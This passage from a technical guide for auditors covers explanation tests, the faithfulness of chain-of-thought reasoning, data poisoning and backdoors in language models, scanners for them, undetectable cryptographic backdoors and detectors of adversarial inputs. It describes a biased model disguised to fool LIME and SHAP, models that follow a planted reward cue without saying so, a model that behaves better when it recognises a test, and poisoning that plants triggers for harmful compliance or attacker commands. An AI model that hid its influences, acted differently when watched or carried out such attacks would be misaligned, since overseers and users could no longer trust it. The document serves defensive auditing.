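An auditor could adapt the two-object test for the X-ray classifier. The supplier would train a copy on images in which a small mark in one corner always determines the label, and the auditor would check whether the heat map highlights the mark. Unlike most tests of explanations, this one has a known right answer. Passing would show only that the method can find an obvious cue, and signs of disease may be fainter and more spread out.

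Researchers still use randomisation tests on newer kinds of network, as *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) does. Failing is a good reason to reject an explanation method, but passing is only weak evidence that it works. A program that displayed the model's parameters as coloured dots would always pass, because the dots would change with the parameters.

### Stability and usefulness to people

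A stability test makes a small change to the input that doesn't affect the model's output, then checks whether the explanation stays the same. Suppose a tester adds faint noise to 200 X-rays, and on average only 40 of the 100 pixels that the explanation ranked highest in each image remain in the top 100. Two radiologists who received slightly different files of the same scan could then see different reasons for the same result.

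Deliberate changes can have more drastic effects. Ghorbani and colleagues showed that some explanations are highly sensitive to small changes that don't affect the prediction. Dombrowski and colleagues altered images imperceptibly to produce whatever saliency map they wanted. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) cites both results as reasons for caution.

A stable explanation is not necessarily faithful to the model. For example, an edge detector gives very stable maps that have nothing to do with the model. And if the model switches from one pattern to another after a small change, a faithful explanation has to change too.

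Other tests measure whether explanations help people. Lundberg and Lee reported user studies in which SHAP values matched human intuition better than several earlier methods. Matching intuition would be a poor sign, however, if the model had learned something unnatural, such as judging X-rays by the hospital's stamp, because a faithful explanation would then seem strange to people.

Measuring decisions is more useful than measuring opinions. A test could show one group of radiologists only the classifier's output, a second group the output and its heat maps, and a third group heat maps from a randomised model. If the second and third groups do equally well, the true maps add nothing beyond the effect of having a picture to look at. A hospital shouldn't assume that the maps help, because in an experiment on apartment prices by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, people who could see a model's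 workings were worse at noticing its large mistakes.

### A model built to show harmless explanations

The tests described so far assume that the supplier is honest. Slack and colleagues considered a lender that wants to discriminate and knows that a regulator will inspect its model with LIME or SHAP.

Their attack exploits the artificial applicants that both methods create. The lender trains a detector to tell real applications from altered copies, then combines two models:

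- If the application looks real, a biased model decides.
- If it looks artificial, a harmless model decides.

Customers always meet the biased model. The explanation program sends mostly artificial applications, so its results describe the harmless one.

Slack and colleagues tried this attack on three datasets, with biased models that decided purely by race or gender. The table gives the results when the harmless model used a single innocent feature. The middle columns show how often the attack removed race or gender from first place in the explanation. The last column shows how often the model disguised to fool SHAP still made the same decision as the openly biased one.

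| Data | Hidden factor | Hidden from LIME | Hidden from SHAP | Same decision (SHAP version) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, 6,172 defendants | Race | 100% | 84% | 91% |
| Communities and Crime, 1,994 communities | Race | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| German Credit, 1,000 borrowers | Gender | 91% | 85% | 80% |

The versions designed for LIME matched the biased model's decisions every time. SHAP was harder to fool. When the harmless model used two innocent features instead of one, the attack succeeded on only 67% of the COMPAS cases and 71% of the communities. The lender also has to choose which method to fool, because a model disguised against LIME did not fool SHAP. If the two methods give very different explanations, an auditor should find out why, although such differences can also occur without an attack.

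*SHLIME* (2025) proposes a defence that combines the two methods. An auditor also has simpler options that don't rely on explanations. These models gave one answer to one group and the opposite answer to the other, so counting decisions by gender or race would have exposed them. The auditor should take the decisions from the lender's records of real applications, since a model can't make those look fair without changing how it treats real applicants. The auditor can also change only the gender in each real application and rerun the scorer. Most of the altered applications would still look real, so the detector would have trouble spotting them.

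A more careful lender could discriminate through a correlated field such as postcode, and changing the recorded gender would not reveal that. The count would still show a gap between groups, but the auditor would have to work out whether a legitimate difference explains it. White-box access helps the auditor detect the disguise, because a credit scorer has no obvious need for a program that checks whether an application looks artificial.

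### Whether written reasoning matches what drove the answer

Language models can generate explanations of their answers in words, and many now write out their reasoning before they answer, which researchers call a chain of thought. The model produces this text in the same way as any other text, so it may leave out factors that influenced the answer, even though it resembles an account of how the model reached it.

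Researchers can test whether a model's stated reasoning produced its answer by editing that reasoning. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which researchers cut Claude models' reasoning short, inserted mistakes into it or reworded it. If the answer stays the same when half the steps are missing, those steps probably didn't produce it.

Another test is to plant an influence and see whether the model mentions it. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) asked Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, and it always gave one. When they added a line of code indicating that even numbers would earn a reward, it almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The effect depended on the exact wording of the prompt, but in this set-up the reward clearly changed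 the answer.

Models trained to reason at length do better in such tests. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found them generally more faithful than other models but "still not entirely faithful". Some of the evidence for the improvement is narrow. According to *Lie to Me*, one comparison of three reasoning models with ordinary ones used only hints about what the user believed, on a single set of exam questions.

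A lender can run a similar test on the model that reads applicants' letters. It could take 500 letters, change only the applicant's name to one that suggests a different nationality, and compare the recommendations. If 40 recommendations change and the reasoning never mentions nationality, the written reasons for those 40 are incomplete. If none change, the lender has learned only about the effect of names, and the reasoning could still omit some other influence that the lender didn't test.

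People who monitor a model may care less about faithfulness than about whether they can catch its mistakes. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) argue in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* that these are separate properties, and they give an example of each without proof of the other.

In the first case, three open models analysed computer code for security flaws. The researchers found a pattern in one model's internal activity that was associated with identifying a flaw. Removing it changed the model's verdict in 15 of 59 cases, while removing random patterns changed the verdict in 5 to 11. This is modest evidence that the stated step played a part in the answer. Yet a jury of three OpenAI models, which could see the code, the reasoning and the reference answer, correctly graded only 42% of the same model's analyses. Labelling every analysis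 "correct" would have been right for 53%. Across all three models, the jury identified 4 of 34 incorrect analyses as incorrect. The strongest juror was GPT-5.4, and newer models might do better.

In the second case, the researchers gave models exam questions with a hint from a supposed authority. A monitor correctly identified the answers that the hint had changed, but so did a rule that used only the final answer, so the test did not show that the reasoning helped. Seven analyses of the model's internals failed to find a compact mechanism behind the effect. Li and colleagues want anyone making a claim about oversight to state which steps in the argument they tested and which they assumed. An auditor could ask the same of a supplier that offers its model's reasoning as an explanation.

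### Reading a model's internal activity

Written reasoning may also become less useful as models improve. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. If models do more of their reasoning without writing it out, explanations have to come from their *activations*, the numbers they calculate between input and output.

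Researchers once hoped to describe a network's mechanisms completely, as an engineer can describe a program. Two leading teams have moved away from that goal. Nanda, Engels and colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that Google DeepMind's team would focus on practical problems instead. On 3 December 2026, Lindsey described a similar shift at Anthropic toward work that could improve safety within 18 months.

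Networks are difficult to explain partly because some connections can appear to serve a function but are irrelevant to the model's behaviour or even harm it. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) study such connections in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, using a single-layer model far simpler than any commercial one. These connections may arise because a network has to pass many concepts through a limited number of channels.

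In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata, a researcher at the company Goodfire, disagrees that networks are so tangled, arguing that older image networks were hard to read because of ordinary design problems and that with an improved design, 99–100% of the neurons in the last layer are easy to interpret. Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis, and The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that it has attracted interest at OpenAI. Even if each neuron is readable, an auditor would still have to combine information from millions of them to explain one decision.

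Anthropic's most readable tool so far is the natural language autoencoder, which translates activations into text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained two copies of a language model together. One describes an activation in words, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. The training reduces the average squared difference between the original and the rebuilt version:

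loss = average of ‖*h* − rebuilt *h*‖²

Here *h* is the activation, a long list of numbers. The finished tools recovered 60–80% of the variation in the activations. Guessing the average every time would recover 0%.

This score measures how much information the text carries, which is not quite the same as whether the text is true. The descriptions often include false details. A description of a passage about Korean historical records, for example, might name a source that the passage never mentions. General themes were more reliable, as were claims that recurred over several neighbouring words. But the researchers could check only claims about the model's input text, because there is no record of the model's thoughts to check other claims against.

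Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore looked for other evidence. In the odd-number experiment, the descriptions referred to a reward for even numbers. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the text, converted the difference back into an activation and added it to the model, which then gave odd numbers much more often. In another case, an early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The descriptions suggested that it had identified the user as a native Russian speaker, and the team then found faulty training examples that paired translated questions with untranslated answers. The tool is therefore useful for suggesting causes, provided that someone checks them another way.

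Researchers have used evidence from inside a model to correct at least one misleading test result. When Anthropic assessed Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, the rate of misaligned behaviour in its tests fell to 0%, but the model had also become better at recognising that it was being tested. When researchers suppressed the internal activity associated with that recognition, the rate rose to about 8%, according to Nanda and colleagues.

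In October 2026, Ayonrinde and Lindsey presented in *Circuits Updates* a more reliable way to read concepts from a model's middle layers, though the result is preliminary. Lindsey argues that concern about models' written reasoning makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect activations directly. Such monitors need access to the model's internals, which a hospital or lender that rents a model usually doesn't have.

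### Explanation duties that a test can support

The best-supported duty for lenders is to tell an applicant how a change in their data would have affected the decision. Such a statement, called a counterfactual, is either true or false for a given version of the scorer, and an authority can check thousands of them automatically. The authority could also require lenders to include fields that applicants can't change when searching for counterfactuals, which would make the explanation letters more useful for contesting decisions.

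How well an auditor can test an explanation of the principles "actually applied" depends on the kind of model. In their certification scheme, Forster and colleagues ask suppliers to list the branch that a decision tree followed, or the largest coefficients in a linear model. Both are exact, because they are parts of the calculation itself. For a neural network, the lender can report Shapley values, and an auditor can confirm the arithmetic if the lender names the comparison group. But the auditor can't confirm that a few numbers convey how the fields worked together. For example, a debt can have a Shapley value of 0 even when the applicant's approval depended on it.

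Heat maps can support human oversight under Article 14 if a trial shows that radiologists overrule more of the classifier's mistakes with the maps than without them. Randomisation and planted marks are inexpensive ways to reject a bad method before running the trial. If a supplier has used neither, it has shown only that its maps look convincing.

A language model's own account of its decision is the kind of explanation that tests support least. An auditor can prove that an account leaves something out by adding information to the input that changes the decision but that the model doesn't mention, though passing any number of these tests doesn't prove that an account is complete. If a lender has to give applicants true reasons, it would be safer to use the language model to extract figures from their letters, have a person check a sample, and use a scorecard to make the decision.

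## Detecting poisoned training data and tampered models

Tests of accuracy, robustness and explanations depend on the inputs a tester tries, so they can miss a fault that appears only when an attacker triggers it. To find such a fault, an auditor has to examine the training data or the model itself.

### What attackers want and how little data they need

Someone who poisons training data may want one of the following results:

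- General damage, which makes the model worse for everyone. An ordinary accuracy test usually reveals it.
- A targeted error, in which the model misjudges one particular case, such as a certain company's loan application. A test reveals the error only if it includes that case.
- A backdoor, in which the model misbehaves whenever an input contains a trigger, such as a small mark in the corner of an X-ray. A test reveals it only if the tester happens to use the trigger.

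Researchers used to assume that to poison a large language model, an attacker had to control a fixed share of its training text, such as 0.1%. A model with 13 billion parameters might train on 260 billion tokens (words or parts of words), so the attacker would have to plant 260 million of them.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a joint project of Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, on about 20 tokens per parameter. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training text, each containing some ordinary text, a trigger phrase and then gibberish. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double the usual amount of text, and ran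 every combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

The backdoor worked if a model wrote gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. The team measured this with perplexity, which is higher when text is harder to predict. A rise of 50 after the trigger meant the text was noticeably garbled. With 250 poisoned documents, perplexity rose by more than 200 at every model size, even though the largest model had seen more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. With 100 documents, the attack failed. The 250 documents held about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the largest model's training text.

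The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning, the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. The backdoor made a model comply with harmful requests that it would otherwise refuse. The attack needed about the same number of poisoned examples whether the training data had 1,000 clean examples or 100,000.

The evidence that the required number of poisoned documents stays roughly constant is stronger than the evidence for the figure of 250. That figure comes from tests on models much smaller than today's leading ones, using a backdoor that produces gibberish, one of the behaviours Anthropic itself calls "low-stakes". Souly and colleagues also didn't test whether a backdoor planted in the original training text survives fine-tuning. In a related experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German.

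A year later, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, showed that a more dangerous backdoor can survive later training on clean data. They poisoned 0.1% of the training text for models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, then used only clean data to turn each model into an agent that runs commands on a computer. When the trigger was ordinary text in the user's request, the largest model produced the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts for 92.7% of requests, compared with 51.9% for the middle model and 13.1% for the smallest. The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on standard benchmarks, so testing their capabilities would not have revealed the backdoor.

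The attack was much weaker when the trigger was a rare string hidden in material the agent read. In this setup, the largest model produced the command for 10.5% of requests. In a single run with only 2,500 poisoned documents, it did so for 1.4%.

Larger models are sometimes less vulnerable to poisoning. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) describes poison that made models favour one name over another without a trigger. After fine-tuning, a model with 65 million parameters kept about 40% of the effect, while models ten to twenty times larger kept less than 15%. Fine-tuning may weaken a general preference more easily than a behaviour that appears only with a trigger, because clean examples never contain the trigger and so don't correct the behaviour.

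### Provenance records and integrity checks

The earliest defence is to record where each item of training data came from, when the developer obtained it and who could have changed it. The developer can also store a hash of each item, which is a short string of characters that a standard formula computes from the file. Changing even one pixel of an image changes its hash, and nobody has a practical way to make a different file with the same hash.

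Suppose the maker of the X-ray classifier collects 200,000 images from five hospitals and stores a hash of each image and label pair. Before every training run, a program recomputes the hashes and rejects any pair that doesn't match. If an employee later changes a label from "urgent" to "routine", the program will detect it unless the employee can also edit the stored hashes. But it can't detect the corner marks if a contributor added them before uploading the images.

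Taking training data from a reputable source is only a partial safeguard against poisoning. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text, which would amount to about 0.27% of one widely used training collection. That share is far larger than the shares of poisoned data that worked in their own experiments.

Provenance records also can't expose the fraud ring that repays small loans to mislead the credit scorer, because the repayments are real and accurately recorded. The lender could limit the damage by capping how much new accounts influence each round of training, but the scorer would then learn more slowly about honest new customers.

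Records are most useful once somebody has found a problem. If a radiologist notices a marked image, the developer can look up who contributed it, find everything else that person supplied and identify which versions of the classifier trained on that person's data. Without records, the developer may have to search the whole collection or discard it.

### Filtering outliers and duplicates

The next defence is to search the data for suspicious items. A duplicate filter finds identical or nearly identical records, so it catches an attacker who copies one poisoned example hundreds of times. An outlier filter finds records unlike the rest, such as an applicant with an income of €90,000 and no employer.

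Hu and colleagues point out that, for language models, such a filter has to catch almost every poisoned document. In the gibberish experiments, 250 poisoned documents were enough for the attack to work, but 100 were not. If an attacker plants 10,000 documents, a filter that catches 95% of them leaves 500, which is still more than enough. It would have to catch 99% to leave only 100. The poison in Hu and colleagues' most effective attack was also varied, ordinary-looking prose, which is hard for a filter to detect.

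Filters can also remove valuable data. A chest X-ray of a patient with a rare deformity is an outlier, but the classifier needs such images to handle similar patients. A person should therefore review what the filter removes, or at least a sample of it.

### Spectral signatures

A poisoned image that looks normal in the raw data may stand out in a trained model's internal responses. If a mark in the corner of an image reliably predicts the label "routine", training will strengthen the model's internal response to that mark. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018) used this effect to find poisoned images in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*. The signal was too weak when they applied their method to the raw pixels.

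The defender needs the training data and an upper limit on how many poisoned examples a class could contain. The method then works as follows:

1. Train a network on all the data, including any poison.
2. Take all the examples with one label and record each one's *representation*, the list of numbers that a late layer of the network computes for it.
3. Centre the representations by subtracting their average from each one.
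4. Find the direction in which the centred representations vary most. In mathematical terms, this is the top right singular vector of the matrix whose rows are the centred representations.
5. Give each example a score, which is the square of its projection onto that direction:

   score(*i*) = [ (*R*(*x*ᵢ) − average *R*) · *v* ]²

6. Remove the examples with the highest scores. The number to remove is 1.5 times the upper limit.
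7. Repeat steps 2 to 6 for every other label, then train a new network from scratch on what remains.

Here *R*(*x*ᵢ) is the representation of example *i*, and *v* is the direction of greatest variation, scaled to length 1.

Suppose ten X-rays carry the label "routine" and the network represents each by two numbers. Four clean images are at (0, 1), four are at (0, −1), and two poisoned ones are at (5, 0). The average is (1, 0). Subtracting it moves the clean images to (−1, 1) and (−1, −1) and the poisoned ones to (4, 0). The images vary most along the first number, so each image's score is the square of that number, which is (−1)² = 1 for clean images and 4² = 16 for poisoned ones. If the defender assumed at most two poisoned images, the method removes both poisoned ones and one clean one.

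Tran and colleagues proved that the method works if the two groups are far enough apart:

(distance between the group averages)² ≥ 6σ² / ε

In this formula, ε is the poisoned share of the class, and σ² is a limit on how much either group varies in any direction. If 10% of the class is poisoned, the two groups' averages must be about 7.7σ apart. At 1%, they must be about 24.5σ apart, because a few examples add little to the overall variation unless they are extreme. Meeting the condition guarantees success, but the method can also work without it. In the ten-image example, the squared distance is 25, below the 30 that the condition requires.

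The researchers tested the method on CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 training images per category. They added 250 or 500 images with a wrong label and a small mark, such as one coloured pixel. The table shows four of their results. The last column gives the error rate of a network trained without poisoned images, since even that network sometimes makes the mistake the attacker wants.

| Category the attacker wants | Poisoned images added | Left after removal | Attack success before | Attack success after | Clean network |
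|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird | 250 | 57 | 74.2% | 2.0% | 1.2% |
| Bird | 500 | 7 | 89.8% | 1.5% | 1.2% |
| Cat | 250 | 24 | 83.3% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| Deer | 250 | 0 | 99.3% | 1.1% | 1.0% |

Accuracy on ordinary images stayed between 92% and 93%. The removal step left the most poison where the backdoor had been least reliable, probably because the network had responded less strongly to the mark. Even there, too little poison remained to rebuild the backdoor.

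The method discards many clean images. With an upper limit of 250 poisoned images, it removes 375 images from each of the ten categories, because the defender doesn't know which one the attacker chose. At least 3,500 of the 3,750 discarded images are clean. CIFAR-10 can spare them, but an X-ray collection might lose many of its unusual cases.

An attacker can also avoid leaving the trace. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) describes poisoned images that have plausible labels and no visible trigger, so the network represents them much like clean ones. The researchers made the defence's task easier by specifying which category was poisoned. The defence flagged 135 images in a category with 100 poisoned ones, but for most pairs of categories it found none of the poisoned images. In its best case, it found almost half.

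Developers have applied spectral signatures to other kinds of model. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025), for example, applies them to models that process computer code. However, the original method doesn't suit the main training stage of a language model, because it sorts data by label and raw text has no labels.

Backdoors in language models can leave internal traces. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026) summarises a research programme started in 2020 by IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services. The programme's evaluators trained linear probes, simple formulas that sort a model's activations into two groups, to recognise when a backdoor was active. The probes' average AUROC was 0.998 if the attacker's text had always come directly after the trigger in training, but 0.865 if it could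 come anywhere later. *LLM Forensics* (2026) also reports near-perfect separation of prompts with and without a trigger. In both cases, the researchers already had the trigger, so the results don't show that an auditor could find a backdoor without knowing its trigger.

### Scanning finished models

A hospital that downloads a model usually can't see its training data, so it has to examine the model itself. The model file may also contain ordinary malware. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) warns that loading such a file can run an attacker's code. Standard malware scanners can detect such code, and comparing the file's hash with the publisher's shows whether anyone changed the file after publication. Neither check detects a backdoor that the publisher's training put into the model's parameters.

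Teams in the TrojAI programme settled on two ways to search for backdoors. Weight analysis looks for unusual statistical patterns in a model's parameters, usually by comparing them with those of models known to be clean. It is fast but worked less well on large models. Trigger inversion searches for an input change that makes the model give the same wrong answer in many cases. It needs much more computing but was arguably the most successful approach in the programme's competitions.

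False alarms were a persistent problem. Trigger inversion resembles the search for an adversarial example, and *DISTIL* (2025) notes that existing methods can confuse adversarial examples with backdoor triggers. Clean models also learn accidental shortcuts that behave like backdoors. A classifier that has seen cows only on grass may label anything on grass a cow, and an attacker could exploit that weakness without having planted it. A hospital would want to know about such a shortcut, but would be wrong to accuse the supplier of sabotage.

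Good competition scores also did not always carry over to slightly different models. In one round on language models, four teams' detectors separated clean from backdoored models perfectly. The evaluators then tested these detectors on 12 models whose backdoors worked less than 95% of the time. Performance varied widely, and the worst detector did little better than guessing. In an earlier round on question-answering models, unreliable backdoors had affected detection only slightly. Reese and colleagues also found that many detectors were very sensitive to training settings, such as the learning rate, which controls how much each example changes the parameters.

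Scanners from 2026 use more specific clues. Microsoft's scanner, described in *Extracting and Reconstructing LLM Backdoor Triggers* (2026), relies on language models' tendency to memorise the training text that created the backdoor. It first gets the model to reproduce fragments of its training data and collects phrases that recur. It then tests each phrase for two signs of a trigger: the model focuses on the phrase almost regardless of the rest of the prompt, and its output becomes unusually predictable. The scanner doesn't need the exact wording, because an approximate trigger often works too. *TokenScanner* (2026) reports the same for image generators.

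Two other methods examine how fine-tuning changed a model's parameters, so they also need the original model. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) compares the change with the changes in clean fine-tuned models. *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (2026) gives a language model a one-page summary of the change and asks it whether the fine-tuned model has a backdoor. Microsoft's figures in the table come from *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) and cover backdoors with a fixed output.

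| Scanner | Backdoored models caught | Clean models flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's trigger search | 36 of 41 | 0 of 13 |
| Comparison of parameter changes, after a correction | 50 of 50 | 0 of 6 |
| Language model reading a summary, small test | 18 of 18 | 0 of 54 |

These results don't show which scanner is best, because each team built its own backdoored models. The tests also included few clean models. Even if Microsoft's scanner wrongly flagged one clean model in five, it would have about a 5% chance of flagging none of 13.

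The comparison of parameter changes at first flagged two of the six clean models, which were unusual only in being trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate. The TrojAI evaluators had found the same kind of sensitivity. Correcting for the overall size of each change removed the false alarms. The language model also did worse outside the small test. It missed seven backdoored models in all. Five of these had only 4% poisoned data, and the summary for each contained just one or two relevant lines.

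Microsoft's scanner works best on backdoors with one fixed output and can't examine a model that a customer only rents. For backdoors that make a model write insecure code in varying ways, it reconstructed a working trigger in most of the six models tested. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tests the memorisation step separately, on a model whose backdoor responds to people obsessed with Harry Potter. Only one of the 512 texts that the model generated without a prompt was related to the backdoor. Microsoft recommends using its scanner alongside other defences.

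Backdoors are hard to remove completely, even after a scanner finds them. TrojAI's methods could weaken them, but Reese and colleagues conclude that nobody can be certain a treated model is completely free of backdoors. A developer who has the training data can remove the poisoned examples and retrain the model, but a hospital that has only the model should usually replace it.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

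*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved that some backdoors escape every practical scanner if standard cryptographic assumptions hold. In the paper's example, a bank hires a company to train a loan classifier. The company returns an accurate model with a hidden backdoor, then sells applicants a "profile-cleaning" service. It tells each customer how to change a few minor details, such as the last digits of the loan amount, so that the bank approves the application.

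One version of the attack uses a digital signature, a code that anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The company adds a component to the model that changes the decision if the minor details form a valid signature for the rest of the application. A tester who can only submit applications would have to break the signature scheme to see anything unusual. More training wouldn't necessarily remove the component. But an auditor who can read the model might notice it, so the proof covers only black-box access.

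Another version can evade detection even with white-box access. Some training methods start by drawing random numbers that become a permanent part of the model. The company runs the agreed method on the agreed data but draws those numbers from a secretly structured source. Distinguishing them from truly random numbers would require solving a problem that cryptographers believe no efficient program can solve. An auditor could therefore inspect the parameters, training data and random numbers and still find nothing. Spectral signatures can't detect this tampering either, because the training data aren't poisoned.

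The white-box proof covers two fairly simple kinds of model, one of them a network with a single hidden layer. It doesn't show whether such backdoors are also possible in deep networks, such as those used to interpret X-rays or generate text. If someone can plant such a backdoor in a model trained to resist attack, no efficient test, including a robustness test, will distinguish the result from a robust model, even though every input has an adversarial example.

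### Defences that remain possible

The undetectable backdoors require an attacker who controls the training, and someone who can only contribute data has less power. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers attackers who teach a model a secret trigger rule through the labels of poisoned examples. If 500 labelled examples are enough for the model to learn the rule, a defender with 500 similar examples can run the same training and learn it too. The attacker therefore can't plant a rule that is too hard for such a defender to learn. However, the defender first has to obtain examples of triggered inputs, perhaps from an earlier attack, and the proof is about working out the rule, not noticing that a backdoor exists.

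A customer can also verify the training instead of the model. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the company prove mathematically that it ran the agreed program with random numbers the customer supplied, so that it can't choose structured ones. Producing the proof takes considerably more computing than the training. The approach also works only if the customer can specify the training program, which a lender that hires a company for its expertise usually can't do.

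Some methods make a backdoor harmless without finding it. The customer can add random noise to each input, as in randomised smoothing, to mask the attacker's small changes. This requires a limit on the size of those changes, and an attacker who knows the noise level can prepare a backdoor that withstands the noise.

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, showed that in some cases a customer can provably remove the effect of even an undetectable backdoor. Their approach depends on known patterns in the correct answers. Suppose the right answer to any input is a fixed weighted sum of its numbers, and the arithmetic wraps around like a clock. For any random shift *r*:

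answer(*x*) = answer(*x* + *r*) − answer(*r*)

The customer runs the model on *x* + *r* and on *r*, then subtracts the second output from the first. Each input is completely random on its own, so a trigger in *x* never reaches the model. If the model is wrong on 1% of random inputs, the result is wrong at most 2% of the time, and repeating this with new values of *r* makes errors rarer. Nobody knows of a comparable rule that links the correct diagnosis of one X-ray to those of two random-looking images, so the hospital can't use this defence.

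### Evidence for an assessor

Article 15(5) of the AI Act names data poisoning and model poisoning. A provider can show what it did to prevent a backdoor and how well its checks work, but it can't prove that its model has none.

| Evidence | What an assessor can check | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| Sources and hashes of all training data | Recompute a sample of hashes and trace items to their sources | Poison that was present when the data arrived |
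| Record of what the filters removed | Review a sample of removed and retained items | Poison that resembles ordinary data |
| Trial with deliberately planted poison | Choose the poison and measure attack success before and after the defence | Attacks unlike those in the trial |
| Scan of the finished model | Rerun the scanner, and test it on known clean and backdoored models | Backdoors the scanner wasn't designed for |
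| Training code, settings and random numbers | Repeat part of the training and compare the results | Tampering in parts the assessor didn't repeat |

The trial with planted poison is the most informative for a supplier that trains its own classifier. An independent team could prepare 20 poisoned copies of the training data, including some with plausible labels and no visible trigger, without telling the developers what it had changed. If the defence neutralised all 20 backdoors, the 95% lower bound on its success rate against similar attacks would be about 86%. The supplier should also report how many clean images the defence discarded and whether accuracy fell for patients with rare conditions.

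Such a trial means training the model at least 20 times, which is practical for a credit scorer but not for a large language model. A lender that builds on another company's language model has to rely on the developer's records, a scan of the model's parameters if it can obtain them, and limits on what the model may do. For example, the lender could use the model only to extract figures from applicants' letters. This would limit the harm that a hidden trigger could do and also make it easier to give true explanations.

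## Detecting altered inputs while a system is running

Checks on training data and model files can't stop someone from altering an input once the system is in use. A developer can add a detector, which examines each input as it arrives and holds back any that look wrong. In practice, detection has turned out to be almost as hard as making the classifier itself robust, even though a detector only has to flag an altered input, not classify it correctly.

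### A classifier with a third answer

With a detector, the X-ray classifier can decline to decide by answering "reject" instead of "urgent" or "routine". *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) defines such a system as robust on an image if it labels the unaltered image correctly and either rejects or correctly labels every altered version within the limit. Rejecting an unaltered image counts as an error.

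Many detectors measure how far an input's representation in a late layer of the network is from those of the training data. Suppose the layer represents each X-ray by two numbers, and the routine training images cluster around (1, 1), with 99% within a distance of 2. A new image labelled "routine" has the representation (3, 4). Its distance from the centre is √(2² + 3²), or about 3.6, so the detector rejects it. *GraphRectify* (2026) notes that such intermediate activations carry useful signals beyond the model's confidence in its answer.

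Another approach compares the output for an input with the output for a simplified copy. *Comprehensive Survey on Adversarial Examples in Cybersecurity* (2024) describes a version that compresses the input and treats any notable difference between the two outputs as a sign of attack. If an X-ray scores 0.3 for "urgent" but its blurred copy scores 0.7, a faint pattern that blurring destroys may have lowered the original score. But blurring can erase a hairline fracture too, so the comparison will flag some unaltered images.

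A detector can also look for patterns across many queries. An attacker who can't see the model's parameters may have to submit hundreds of nearly identical images to learn which changes affect the output. The system can store a compact fingerprint of each image and raise an alarm when one account sends too many close matches. A lender could similarly look for applications that differ only in the stated income. This approach can't catch an attacker who prepares the image on another model and submits it once.

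*USAD* (2026) describes a detector that compares a whole batch of inputs with reference data, much as a drift monitor does. A batch contains more evidence than a single input, but the hospital can't tell from a batch alarm which patient's image to check.

### Unusual inputs and malicious ones

CEN/CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), the draft European cybersecurity standard, lists "deviations from expected operation" as one possible basis for detection, but many deviations are harmless. The survey *Adversarial Examples* (2018) notes that the detectors it covers are based on the assumption that altered inputs come from a different distribution than harmless ones. Such a detector finds unusual inputs, and someone still has to determine whether they are malicious.

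Pulmonary alveolar microlithiasis, a rare disease that fills the lungs with tiny stones, makes an X-ray look white and grainy. The X-ray is far from the training data, and the classifier's output may change when the image is blurred, because blurring removes much of the grain. Both suggest an attack, although nobody has altered the image. An image that a hospital employee has altered by 2% per pixel, however, may look ordinary to a radiologist, and it may also get past the detector if the employee knows how the detector works.

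The hospital can't discard the rejected image, because this patient may need a doctor more than most. It should put rejected images at the top of the radiologist's list, labeled "unusual", and check for tampering separately. If the scanner stores a hash of each new image, the hospital can later check whether the file has changed, which distinguishes an altered image from a rare disease without anyone having to interpret the scan.

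A hash can't reveal an invented income, because the applicant makes it up before the lender receives the data. An honest applicant with an unusual history, such as a musician with 14 employers in one year, can look just as suspicious to a detector. The lender has to check the facts against a payslip or a bank statement.

### Why ten detectors failed

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested ten detectors from seven papers. Three used a second neural network to recognise altered images, three used the main directions in which images or activations vary, and two used other statistical tests. The remaining two checked whether the classifier's answer stayed the same when the image was blurred or the network was randomly changed.

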